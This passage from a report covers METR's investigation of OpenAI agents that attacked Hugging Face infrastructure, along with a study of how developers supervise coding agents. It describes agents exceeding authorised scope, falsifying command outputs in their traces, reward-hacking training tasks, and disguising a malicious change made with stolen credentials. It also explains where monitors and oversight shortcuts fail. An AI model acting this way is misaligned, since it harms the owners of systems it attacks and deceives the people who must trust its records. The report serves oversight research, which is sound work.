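The chains of thought also contradict the suggestion that the agents may not have seen their behaviour as cheating. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that such statements were common in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, although one declined to join the attack and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting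 a human, and none that tried.

### Records that the agents had altered

Some of these agents learned to fake parts of their traces, which are usually harder to fake than an agent's account of itself. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain commands or results that an agent falsified. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it cannot rule out having missed subtler ones.

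OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found false results in the transcripts it received from OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read their plans there. METR is unsure why. OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading them. If so, the practice helped preserve useful evidence in this case. But the agents' lack of concern may also have come from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how scorers work.

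When agents wrote about altering their transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. This is some evidence that the agents were not trying to deceive their supervisors, but an agent could have planned to do so without writing it down.

### AI analysts and limited independence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one analysis, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

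The AI analyst also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

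The counts of agents' motives are therefore one model's interpretation of what other models wrote, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but think they could not have studied so much material in the time they had without AI assistance. Even when a chain of thought is readable, there may be too much text for a person to read.

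The investigation was also less independent than an outside inspection could be. OpenAI requested it, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The company set the dates and questions, could remove non-public information and limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30. METR accepted no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says the report notes any removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its drafting and editing decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

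The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model to which OpenAI had since restricted access. They worked from text and logs, so the case does not show whether white-box tools would have helped. The questions they had agreed to investigate did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI's own account is the main public source on both subjects.

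### Cheating that came to light after the attack

After the attack, OpenAI searched the chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs. Reading the agents' reasoning uncovered forms of cheating that the company had not identified before.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, but it gained access to the program and copied it. As with the lookup-table "compiler", the copy earned a high score, and the reward reinforced the cheating.

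OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one of those runs, the total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing forbidden data, rose sharply. A supervisor who tracked only the total would have missed this rise.

The company knew what to search for because the attack had already happened. Its review shows that the records contained evidence of misaligned behaviour that nobody had used. The review could not detect misbehaviour that left no recognisable sign in the reasoning, actions or outputs, so it gives no detection rate.

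OpenAI says that its current monitor, which examines reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what the monitor should have caught. OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a 1% false alarm rate could have produced hundreds.

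An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Two weeks before the breach, an ordinary security tool had flagged agents taking the same test, and staff let them continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could measure what the chains of thought add by running its monitor on the same records with and without them, but its report does not include this comparison.

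OpenAI also tested a safeguard that it already offers customers, in which a second model reviews commands that need special permission before the agent runs them. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The report again gives no false alarm rate.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company released to a limited number of its own staff. While staff were using it, OpenAI observed failures that its evaluations had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it added new tests and a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions. Such a monitor could catch misbehaviour made up of steps that look harmless individually, like the commands that filled the lookup table.

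### What developers check and what they skip

Most people who supervise agents have no security team behind them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 experienced software developers, most of whom used agents every day. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of supervision:

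- Before giving an agent a task, they set limits on what it could do and wrote standing instructions.
- They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small parts.
- They occasionally watched the agent work.
- They reviewed the result.

The developers spent much of their effort on planning, partly so that they would have less to review later. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were small, so developers could easily wait for the result. Some noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, and said that it sounded confident even then.

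Developers talked most about reviewing finished code, which they found difficult because there was a lot of it and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Whenever they asked for a correction, they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They therefore relied on four shortcuts. The last column of the table is an inference about misaligned agents, not a finding of the study.

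| Shortcut | Why developers use it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan is much quicker to check than code | Steps that the agent dropped or added |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results are easier to review | A program that only stores the expected answers |
| Skimming the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries | There is too much to read | Details that contradict a tidy summary |
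| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer lacks the knowledge to judge | Faults that only an expert would recognise |

The first shortcut is risky because agents often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in real coding sessions. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, although both could make the same mistake. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

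Developers took these shortcuts only some of the time. One read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues depended on someone knowing exactly what the code did. Another gave agents much more freedom with prototypes, where the design mattered less. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is reasonable, since checking everything could take more time than the agent saved. But shortcuts that catch most honest mistakes may work badly against an agent rewarded in training for passing tests.

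Agents sometimes have to ask permission before acting, which gives users another chance to stop them. The interviews provide no figures on how often developers approve these requests. Even an approval rate close to 100% would not prove carelessness, because nearly all the requests might be harmless. To judge whether the requests help people detect misaligned behaviour, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests users refused.

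The interviews, held in July and August 2025, recorded what developers said they did and did not measure how many faults they caught. All the developers used agents that showed their work in some form, so the interviews provide no comparison with supervision without explanations. The developers' habits also suited small tasks that agents finished quickly, but many of the agents in the ExploitGym tests a year later ran for several days.
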